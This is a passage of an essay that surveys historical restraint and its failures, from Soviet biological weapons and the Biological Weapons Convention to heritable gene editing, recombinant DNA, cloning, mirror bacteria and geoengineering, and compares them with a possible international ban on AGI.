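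Meselson finally got permission to investigate in the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relies on a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, interviews with relatives and survivors, gravestones, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. It identifies 77 patients, of whom 66 died and 11 survived. More may have survived, because Meselson's team had no systematic way to find people who had recovered, according to a letter in the Meselson Archive.

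The team then mapped where the patients had been during the day. Of the 66 whose home and workplace they knew, 57 had been in a strip about 4 km long, and three more lived in it. The strip ran from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

The team worked out the date of the release from five army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had begun classes inside the strip on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, and estimated the amount at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

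### Why outsiders couldn't settle it

American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19 within a year, but their evidence was mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. Meselson was sceptical when he reviewed it, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. An American professor who had lived in Sverdlovsk at the time told him he had seen nothing unusual. Even in 1988, Meselson and several colleagues thought the visiting Soviet doctors had made a plausible case for bad meat, though they wanted more evidence.

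The American government had also damaged its credibility. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons, known as "yellow rain", for use in Laos and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others examined samples and argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. People who thought the government had been careless with that accusation had a reason to doubt its claims about Sverdlovsk.

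Proving that anthrax had escaped would not have proved a violation either. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the convention allows. A release of less than a gram of spores could have come from a laboratory experiment as well as from a weapons factory, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still didn't know what work went on at the compound.

Satellites and bookkeeping are less useful for detecting biological weapons than nuclear ones, because there is no scarce material to track. A weapon maker can grow a large stock from a tiny sample in a few weeks, using tanks much like those in a vaccine factory.

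### The defectors and the admission

The first good information about the program came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and the sides agreed to visit some of each other's sites. Alibek joined the Soviet visit to the United States in December 1991. By his own account, he saw that the American weapons plants really had closed, and he soon left his job.

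Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered offensive work to stop that April. In May, a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. The chairman of the committee Yeltsin created to oversee disarmament then said he doubted that explanation.

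Nobody outside Russia can be sure that the program ended. Russia agreed in 1992 to let British and American experts visit its military biological sites, but the three governments never settled the terms. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, conclude that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that Gorbachev had succeeded in ending it. Alibek told RFE/RL (1998) that offensive work was continuing under the label of defence, which Russian officials denied. Alibek had left six years earlier, so his claim is weaker evidence than his account of the 1980s, but outsiders could not check the denial.

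### Why the inspection talks collapsed

After these revelations, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another member complained. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. American officials argued that the protocol wouldn't catch a determined cheater, and that inspectors might learn the trade secrets of drug companies or the weak points of American biodefence.

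Those two complaints conflict, because inspections thorough enough to expose a hidden weapons program would also expose more legitimate secrets. Still, the first complaint had some merit. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment, to see how easily someone could do so without attracting attention. The plant made only harmless bacteria, but it also gave other countries a reason to want inspectors in the United States.

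That December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference broke up without an agreement. Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty.

The group has to report to the next review conference in 2027, and it decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the group's draft report, with recent objections from Iran and Russia. The United States also questioned wording about legally binding verification. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Stiefel and Essix, 2026) describes another dispute, between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes and states that insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons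 program.

When the August session ended, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of it binds anyone unless the members agree on the whole document. Delegates had five working days left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Even an agreement wouldn't bring inspectors soon, because the passages on verification that delegates were still settling in August concern what future discussions should cover.

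### Would inspectors have made the difference?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has a system for verifying compliance, which the biological treaty lacks. Its members declare their stocks and chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check. They declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of it under the organisation's supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Inspection is easier for chemical weapons partly because an army needs tonnes of an agent, and a stock that size is hard to hide or replace quickly.

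Inspectors couldn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. Government forces then dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no treaty could remove from the country. In April 2017 they used sarin again, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

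Investigators from the UN and the OPCW took less than seven months to blame the Syrian government for that attack, whereas 15 years passed between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and the study that traced it to Compound 19. The inspectors removed most of Syria's stockpile and established who had used what was left. But other governments still had to decide whether to punish Syria, and the most powerful ones disagreed. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

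### Did the norm survive the cheating?

The ban on biological weapons arguably failed. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, broke it for more than fifteen years, on a scale no state had attempted before. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa ran a smaller secret program while a full member.

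On a more favourable reading, the ban has worked about as well as anyone could expect. CBW Events points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. No state now admits to having a program, and no army is known to have used germs on a large scale since Japan's did in China during the Second World War. The Soviet Union's secrecy is some evidence that the norm mattered, since a government that didn't care about being caught could have left the treaty.

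I think the evidence that the ban held is much stronger for use than for possession. No state admits to having a program today, but that shows very little, because none did in 1980, when tens of thousands of Soviet citizens were working in one. The US State Department judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs, which both deny. Large attacks would be harder to hide, but the treaty may not be the main reason there haven't been any. Nixon's advisers had good military reasons for not wanting these weapons, and generals in other countries can reach the same conclusion.

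A ban on AGI couldn't rely on this difference between having a weapon and using it. Stored biological weapons are mostly harmless until somebody releases them, so a norm against use protects people even when a state cheats on the ban. Dath ilan's leaders fear that AGI would be dangerous as soon as somebody built it. If a ban on AGI worked only as well as the Biological Weapons Convention, a great power could have tens of thousands of people working on AGI for fifteen years before outsiders learned the project's size.

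## Have scientists held back from research they knew how to do?

Governments want nuclear and biological weapons for war. Scientists have also held back from work with peaceful uses, sometimes before any law required it. This is closer to what dath ilan expects of researchers who take a dangerous idea to the Keepers. The best-documented case is gene editing to make children. Biologists have known roughly how to attempt this since about 2015, but as far as anyone can tell, only one team has done it.

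### What a heritable edit is

CRISPR, a tool that biologists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses, guides a protein to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the protein cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a new sequence that the researchers supplied.

Doctors already use CRISPR on somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. In 2023 American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's blood-forming cells, a change the patient's children do not inherit. An edit to an egg, a sperm or a very early embryo can end up in every cell of the resulting child, including the child's own eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) uses the term heritable editing only when someone uses the edited embryo to start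 a pregnancy, and germline editing when the embryo stays in the laboratory. Far more countries forbid heritable editing than forbid germline editing in this sense.

Editing an embryo can go wrong in two main ways. The tool may change DNA in the wrong places, which is called an off-target effect. Or the embryo may start dividing before the edit is complete, so that only some of its cells carry the change. This is called mosaicism, and it is hard to rule out because the few cells a clinic removes for testing may differ from the ones that become the child.

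### The position in 2015

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China edited human embryos for the first time, using discarded ones that could never have developed. That December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible" to use heritable editing until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory work on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

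This was conditional restraint with no end date, as in dath ilan. But the organisers had no power to enforce it, and they didn't say who would decide when the conditions had been met. In February 2017 an American academy report gave guarded support to creating gene-edited babies, if doctors could do it safely and under strict oversight. The earliest known documents from He Jiankui's trial date from the following month.

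### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) describes how doctors and AIDS groups recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He Jiankui's team planned to disable the CCR5 gene in the couples' embryos. Most strains of HIV need the protein this gene makes to enter a cell, so a child without a working copy should be highly resistant.

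The embryos He Jiankui edited were healthy, and there are easier and cheaper ways to prevent HIV infection. He had already practised on mice, monkeys and more than 300 human embryos, and claimed to have found few or no unwanted changes. In a 2017 talk he said that "a single case of failure could kill the whole field."

Twin girls known as Lulu and Nana were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child, from another couple, was born in 2019. When Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw the manuscript about the twins, he thought the data showed that the editing had gone wrong in ways the authors hadn't acknowledged. The trial's records indicated that at least one fetus was a mosaic.

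### How he was found out

He Jiankui exposed his work on the CRISPR babies by trying to publish it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), he sent the work to *Nature*, which requires scientists to register clinical trials in a public database first. He registered his retroactively, on 8 November 2018. MIT Technology Review found the entry and broke the story on 25 November, and he then announced the births on YouTube.

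Three days later he presented his data at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the experiment for its weak medical purpose, poor design and lack of transparency. It also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The organisers still opposed any immediate use, but even after this first breach they were readier than in 2015 to plan for clinical use.

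Other scientists had known of He Jiankui's intentions. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, heard about the plan before the pregnancies began and told him it was "nuts". He Jiankui told Jaenisch nothing more. Some of his associates urged him to slow down, but the public learned nothing until he registered the trial. A private clinic that wanted paying customers rather than scientific credit would have had no reason to register a trial, and might have continued undetected for years.

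### The punishment and the law

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had implanted edited human embryos, to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court used this general offence because China had no criminal law against implanting edited embryos. A 2003 ministry rule barred fertility clinics from doing it, but lawyers doubted that the rule was legally binding. China has since amended its Civil Code and Criminal Law to prohibit implanting edited human embryos in people or animals. He Jiankui is now free and continues to research gene editing without government support, according to Foong (2025), *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

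Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough count of national rules, surveying 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 70 of them prohibit heritable editing outright, five more prohibit it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permits it. The other 31 have unclear rules or none. Only 23 countries prohibit editing embryos in the laboratory, four of them with exceptions, while 11 explicitly allow it.

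The Center campaigns against heritable editing, and two of its staff helped write the survey, though they published their data so that others could check it. Baylis and colleagues counted guidelines and codes as well as laws, so the 70 are not all criminal bans. China's 2003 rule was a guideline, and it didn't stop He Jiankui.

### The moratorium and the companies

In March 2019 a group including Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, all prominent in genetics, called in *Nature* for a temporary global moratorium on heritable editing. Getz and Dellaire (2019), in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, note that the moratorium would not have applied to laboratory research. No such agreement followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

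Companies then became interested. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, whose ambitions to edit embryos became public in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. In June 2025, about 100 people interested in the field met in Berkeley at the home base of the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. Many rationalists worry about AI, but some evidently don't want the same caution applied to embryos.

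In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that such editing is unsafe and that patients have no compelling need for it. The groups want governments to strengthen their bans, and they want universities and investors to withhold rewards from anyone who goes ahead. They also propose restricting access to equipment and materials.

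These groups have a commercial interest in restraint. Their members sell or develop somatic treatments, and an edited baby with a terrible illness could turn the public against gene therapy in general. Their safety argument isn't wrong because of this. The restraint has the support of an industry that would be hurt if someone broke it, which is unusual and probably helpful.

The groups repeated their call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), but this time they emphasised that heritable editing should stay off-limits until there was strong governance, a compelling medical reason and proof of safety over several generations. That proof would include many years of data from monkeys and other primates. Macaques take roughly four years to mature, so those studies alone could outlast the ten years.

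By late 2026 nobody had announced another edited child, but the technique had improved. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, so it is much less likely to damage a whole chromosome. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli's at Columbia both used it on human embryos and saw fewer of the large errors that ordinary CRISPR causes. Both teams still found mosaicism and off-target changes, and Egli said researchers had climbed a few steps of a long stairway to clinical use.

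Origin tests its editors on cells from donated embryos and hasn't tried to start a pregnancy. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would start one, and Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to change that, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped organise the 2018 summit, fears that clinics will instead open in countries with looser rules. In 2021, the World Health Organization published a framework for overseeing the field, which it was supposed to review within three years. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, which calls global governance fragmented and largely voluntary.

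### Why are there so few edited children?

Fear of harming the child probably explains most of scientists' restraint on embryo editing. Scientists at both summits based their position mainly on safety, and their objections have softened as the tools have improved. Ethical worries about designer babies matter too, but they haven't produced a consensus against editing that would last if the technique became safe. A European survey in July 2026 found more people for embryo editing than against it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*.

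Weak demand for embryo editing has made restraint much easier. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. TecnoAndroid describes a Californian couple who want three or four children and, after three rounds of IVF, have eight embryos with normal chromosomes, three of them free of the father's disease variant. Editing might save such a couple another round. It would matter more to the very few couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease, such as when both parents carry two copies of the harmful variant. Greely says the technique would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction".

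Demand for embryo editing may not stay weak. Somatic gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, whereas Lucas Harrington, before he co-founded Preventive, estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand. Companies already screen embryos for height and IQ, and some critics suspect that the new start-ups' real goal is enhancement, though Tie denies this of Origin. Many more parents might want a taller or cleverer child than need to avoid a rare disease.

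The law did little in 2018, but it matters more now that companies with investors and known addresses want to enter the field. Tie is lobbying Congress because she can't legally do what she wants without its permission.

None of this has stopped the underlying science. Zou and colleagues cite a count of more than ten papers on editing human embryos within five years of Huang's experiment. The scandal made researchers more hesitant about clinical uses, as *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* argues. But laboratories kept improving the tools, so somebody who wanted to break the rule today could do it more competently than He Jiankui did.

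### Recombinant DNA

The scientists at the 2015 summit had in mind an older example, recombinant DNA, which biologists developed in the early 1970s. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to use the technique to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

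In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Scientists appear to have complied, though no law required them to. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Scientists also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into binding conditions for its grants in 1976.

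Some scientists objected. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think it was a mistake, and Joshua Lederberg warned that temporary guidelines would become law. The feared accidents didn't occur, and the NIH instead began relaxing its rules within a few years. By 1978 researchers had made bacteria produce human insulin, which went on sale in 1982.

The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months. Scientists adopted it because they feared for safety, and ethical and legal concerns played little part. Demand for the research was very strong, which is presumably why nobody suggested stopping for a decade. The moratorium delayed certain experiments but hardly slowed the science, and it did not bind the Soviet weapons program, which soon adopted the same methods.

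Asilomar succeeded because scientists could investigate the danger in small steps. They could test a weakened bacterium in a sealed room and loosen the rules if it behaved as expected. This approach doesn't work if people can't recover from the first serious failure.

### Human cloning

The sheep Dolly, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists put the nucleus of an udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They needed 277 such eggs to get one living lamb.

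Within weeks of the 1997 announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Many countries then banned human reproductive cloning, though the United States has never passed a federal law against it. The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but members split over whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research. In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed that a cloned baby girl had been born, but it never let anyone test her. Nearly thirty years after the Dolly announcement, no birth of a human clone has been verified.

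Judged only by how long it has lasted, the restraint on human cloning is the most successful of these cases. But hardly anyone wants a clone, and infertile couples have better options. Most people also find the idea repellent, and the safety argument against it is very strong. When Chinese scientists cloned two macaques in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. A doctor who attempted this with women would have to expect many miscarriages and possibly badly ill children. With so little demand and such obvious risk, few people would have tried it even without the bans.

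The science underlying human cloning has also continued. Farmers and pet owners can buy cloned animals, and in 2013 a team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos. The only step not taken is implanting such an embryo in a woman.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics thought the experiments could start one.

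Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This funding pause initially affected 18 projects, though the NIH soon let several resume. The government lifted it in December 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous experiments until officials had written a stricter policy.

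These pauses came closer than the others to stopping research itself, because the danger lies in the experiments. They lasted only one year and a little over three years. The reason was again safety. The pauses worked mainly by withholding funding, so the later American ones didn't stop laboratories that could find other funders. The researchers valued the work highly and resumed it once they were allowed to. Public health officials also wanted some of the results. I think these pauses are evidence that governments can interrupt research they pay for, but weak evidence that they can keep it stopped.

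### Mirror bacteria

In all these cases, scientists called for restraint when they already knew how to do the research or were very close. With mirror life, they called for it before they were close. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule.

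Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A living mirror cell would be slow to break down for the same reason. Immune systems recognise germs partly by shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it. The cell could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody would know how to remove it from the environment.

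In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science*, in a paper published with a 299-page technical report, that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* counts 38 scientists in the group. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received American government money to work towards a mirror cell, but gave the project up. The group thought the capability was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates ten to 30 years.

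Scientists are unusually united against creating mirror life. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone" thought it was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) repeats the remark in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Scientists disagree about how large the danger is and how much research to restrict. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium's reversed chemistry might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, and that it would find less food it could use. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued that mirror organisms are too distant to justify stopping work on mirror molecules.

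Mirror life has so far prompted many conferences and proposals but few binding rules. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. The Straits Times recommends that orders for synthetic DNA and RNA be screened. In July 2026 the think tank RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from making mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms can't work, because the knowledge could spread quickly once one organism existed.

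Dath ilan's leaders reason about AGI in much the same way, but RAND recommends the opposite policy on secrecy. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's view that secrecy is infeasible and destabilising because the materials and skills are available around the world. RAND wants the United States to share its risk assessments with China and build trust through openness. Openness is risky because some people may want mirror life as a weapon or may not believe the warnings. But mirror organisms were a published research goal long before 2024, so it was too late to keep the idea quiet.

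It is also too early to call this restraint a success. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years, so we can learn almost nothing from the fact that nobody did. But some scientists who might have spent the next decade trying have now decided not to. They gave up relatively little, because they can keep working on mirror molecules and no large industry was waiting for the bacteria.

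Scientists will have to give up more if the restrictions also cover earlier steps towards mirror life. For instance, a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that cells use to build proteins, could make mirror drugs much more cheaply. But it would also be one of the biggest steps towards a mirror cell, leaving less to invent for anyone who wants to make mirror life. If scientists forbid it, they give up some useful medicine to prevent an organism that may be decades away.

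## What separates restraint that lasted from restraint that failed?

Restraint may be more common than the best-known cases suggest. Nuclear weapons, germ warfare and gene-edited babies are famous partly because somebody went ahead with them. Several researchers interested in AI have therefore looked for technologies that people could have built but didn't, and they argue that people hold back quite often.

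### Is restraint common?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, collects examples of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Treaties ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam War. Maas also keeps a longer list of about 160 candidates, though he warns that many need much more investigation. He thinks the record is imperfect but better than one would expect from states' interests, and often better than people expected at the time. Kennedy, for example, feared there would be 25 nuclear powers, but there have been far fewer.

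Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that slowing a technology down is ordinary. She lists technologies she guesses are valuable but that safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including nuclear power, gene drives and new recreational drugs. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that valuable things often go slowly even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people assume.

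AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* focuses more narrowly on cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of the harm to others rather than to themselves. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the project has investigated: nuclear power, cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

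### Some examples up close

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The idea appeared in both an American science fiction story and a US government report in May 1941. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Egypt and Iraq all looked into it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020) counts three states that tested such weapons and none that deployed them.

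States went without radiological weapons mostly because they had better weapons, which makes their restraint less impressive than it looks. Potter, Bidgood and colleagues find in *Death Dust* that the American program lost out on funding to chemical and nuclear weapons. Its designers had chosen tantalum-182, which loses half its radioactivity in about four months, so the army would have had to keep replacing its stock. The Soviet Union worked on radiological weapons for about a decade from 1947, partly because it had heard about the American effort. Its interest faded after the American program ended and the main Soviet advocates left. Health and safety mattered less. Three of the historians, interviewed by Kaplan in *Death Dust*, note that the two countries later tried and failed to agree on a treaty banning these weapons.

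The nuclear-powered aircraft is a weaker example. The United States worked on one from 1946 to 1961 and spent about $1 billion without building a prototype or flying a plane on nuclear power, according to the *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) by GAO, Congress's auditor. President Kennedy cancelled the project in his first defence budget. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* quotes him telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote" and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion. Maas attributes the decision to risk as well as cost, but the cost and poor prospects might have led Kennedy to cancel the project even if he had not worried about reactors crashing.

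Maas also mentions OGAS, a Soviet plan from the 1960s for a national computer network to help run the economy. Ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full version. Fear of the technology had little to do with the plan's failure. Its designers badly wanted the network, and a smaller one might well have worked.

Geoengineering comes closer to deliberate restraint. The usual proposal is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and save the world $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists avoided even publishing about it until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. But most climate scientists still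 opposed the idea, so funding was scarce, and environmental groups helped stop both outdoor experiments that researchers had attempted since 2010. Governments won't use an untested method, so blocking small experiments also blocked the technology. Britain has since agreed to fund some small outdoor experiments in climate cooling, so this restraint may be weakening.

The trillions are the benefit to the whole world, though, and AI Impacts puts the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the total. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls uncertainty about who could capture the value "the biggest reason for doubt" about all three investigated cases. Similarly, a drug company would not have earned most of what the world would have gained from vaccines arriving a month earlier.

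### Why the cases are hard to count

Maas thinks people undercount cases of restraint for two reasons. People remember the weapons that got built, while a rejected proposal may survive only in a footnote or a closed archive. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, when officials actually dropped it because they were afraid of it. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, one of the hosts compares this to a bookshelf, where a new book is easier to notice than a missing one.

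But researchers looking for restraint can also count too much of it. Maas's examples of delay include early electric cars, which he says lost to petrol cars because buyers saw petrol as more masculine. A simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time stored very little energy. He also says that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. That is true if you count programs that states only considered, but by Bleek's count, most states that launched a program went on to get the bomb.

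Grace partly acknowledges the problem. Her list includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but she adds that maybe these just aren't useful. When interviewers asked her whether anyone had ever slowed a technology that really was dangerous, she described the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s, and said it was unclear how dangerous those experiments had been. Neither survey can rule out that some apparent restraint hides a secret program, as apparent Soviet compliance with the germ weapons ban did until 1989.

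A fair test case is a technology that was feasible at the time and that somebody able to build it wanted, could have kept enough of the gain from, and still declined. Radiological weapons and human cloning fail this test because there was too little demand for them. The nuclear aircraft fails for the same reason, and it probably wasn't feasible either. South Africa's bomb passes more clearly, since the government had built six and took them apart, although its reasons for wanting them were fading. The biologists who postponed recombinant DNA experiments and dangerous flu research also pass, but those voluntary pauses were short. There are very few cases in which people strongly wanted a technology, could have had it, and went without it for decades.

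### Comparing the technologies

The table compares the technologies in the form that restraint is meant to prevent. For AI, that form is AGI, though the AI entries describe the industry trying to build it.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Heritable gene editing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Strong: fissile material | Weak: stocks grow from a tiny sample | Weak: common laboratory tools | Strong for now: advanced chips |
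| Visibility | Fairly high, but some plants stayed secret | Low: looks like vaccine work | Low until someone announces a birth | High for large data centres, low for what they compute |
| Capable actors | Dozens of states | Most states, some smaller groups | Many laboratories and clinics | A few companies at the frontier, more behind them |
| Profit along the way | Some, from nuclear power | Some, from medicines and vaccines | Little so far | Very large |
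| Military value | Very high | Doubtful for states with other weapons | None at present | High, and possibly decisive |
| Public aversion | Strong | Very strong | Mixed | Widespread worry and widespread use |
| Verification | Good for declared material | No inspectors | No international system | No international system |

Restraint seems to last when few people want the technology, or when those who want it need something scarce that others can monitor. Gene editing requires almost nothing scarce, and there is almost no way to verify compliance, but demand has been weak. Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, but they needed fissile material, which is scarce and can be monitored. Restraint failed most badly in the Soviet biological weapons program, where the government wanted the weapons and could make them in factories that appeared to be civilian. With so few cases and so many differences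 between them, other explanations would fit about as well.

AI companies train their strongest models on many thousands of advanced chips, which very few manufacturers can make. The data centres that house these chips are easy to find because they need a lot of land and electricity, but it is much harder to know what happens inside them. Korzekwa points out that others can soon tell when someone is building nuclear power stations, whereas a data centre that trains AI may look just like one that updates a search engine. This difficulty also explains the entry for verification. Inspectors could count chips, but no treaty provides for this, and a count wouldn't show what the chips were being used for.

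The companies at the frontier are few enough to negotiate in one room. But others are following them, and as methods improve, more of them can reach a given level of capability. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence and targeting. A government that expected AGI to decide the next war would want it for the same reasons governments want nuclear weapons.

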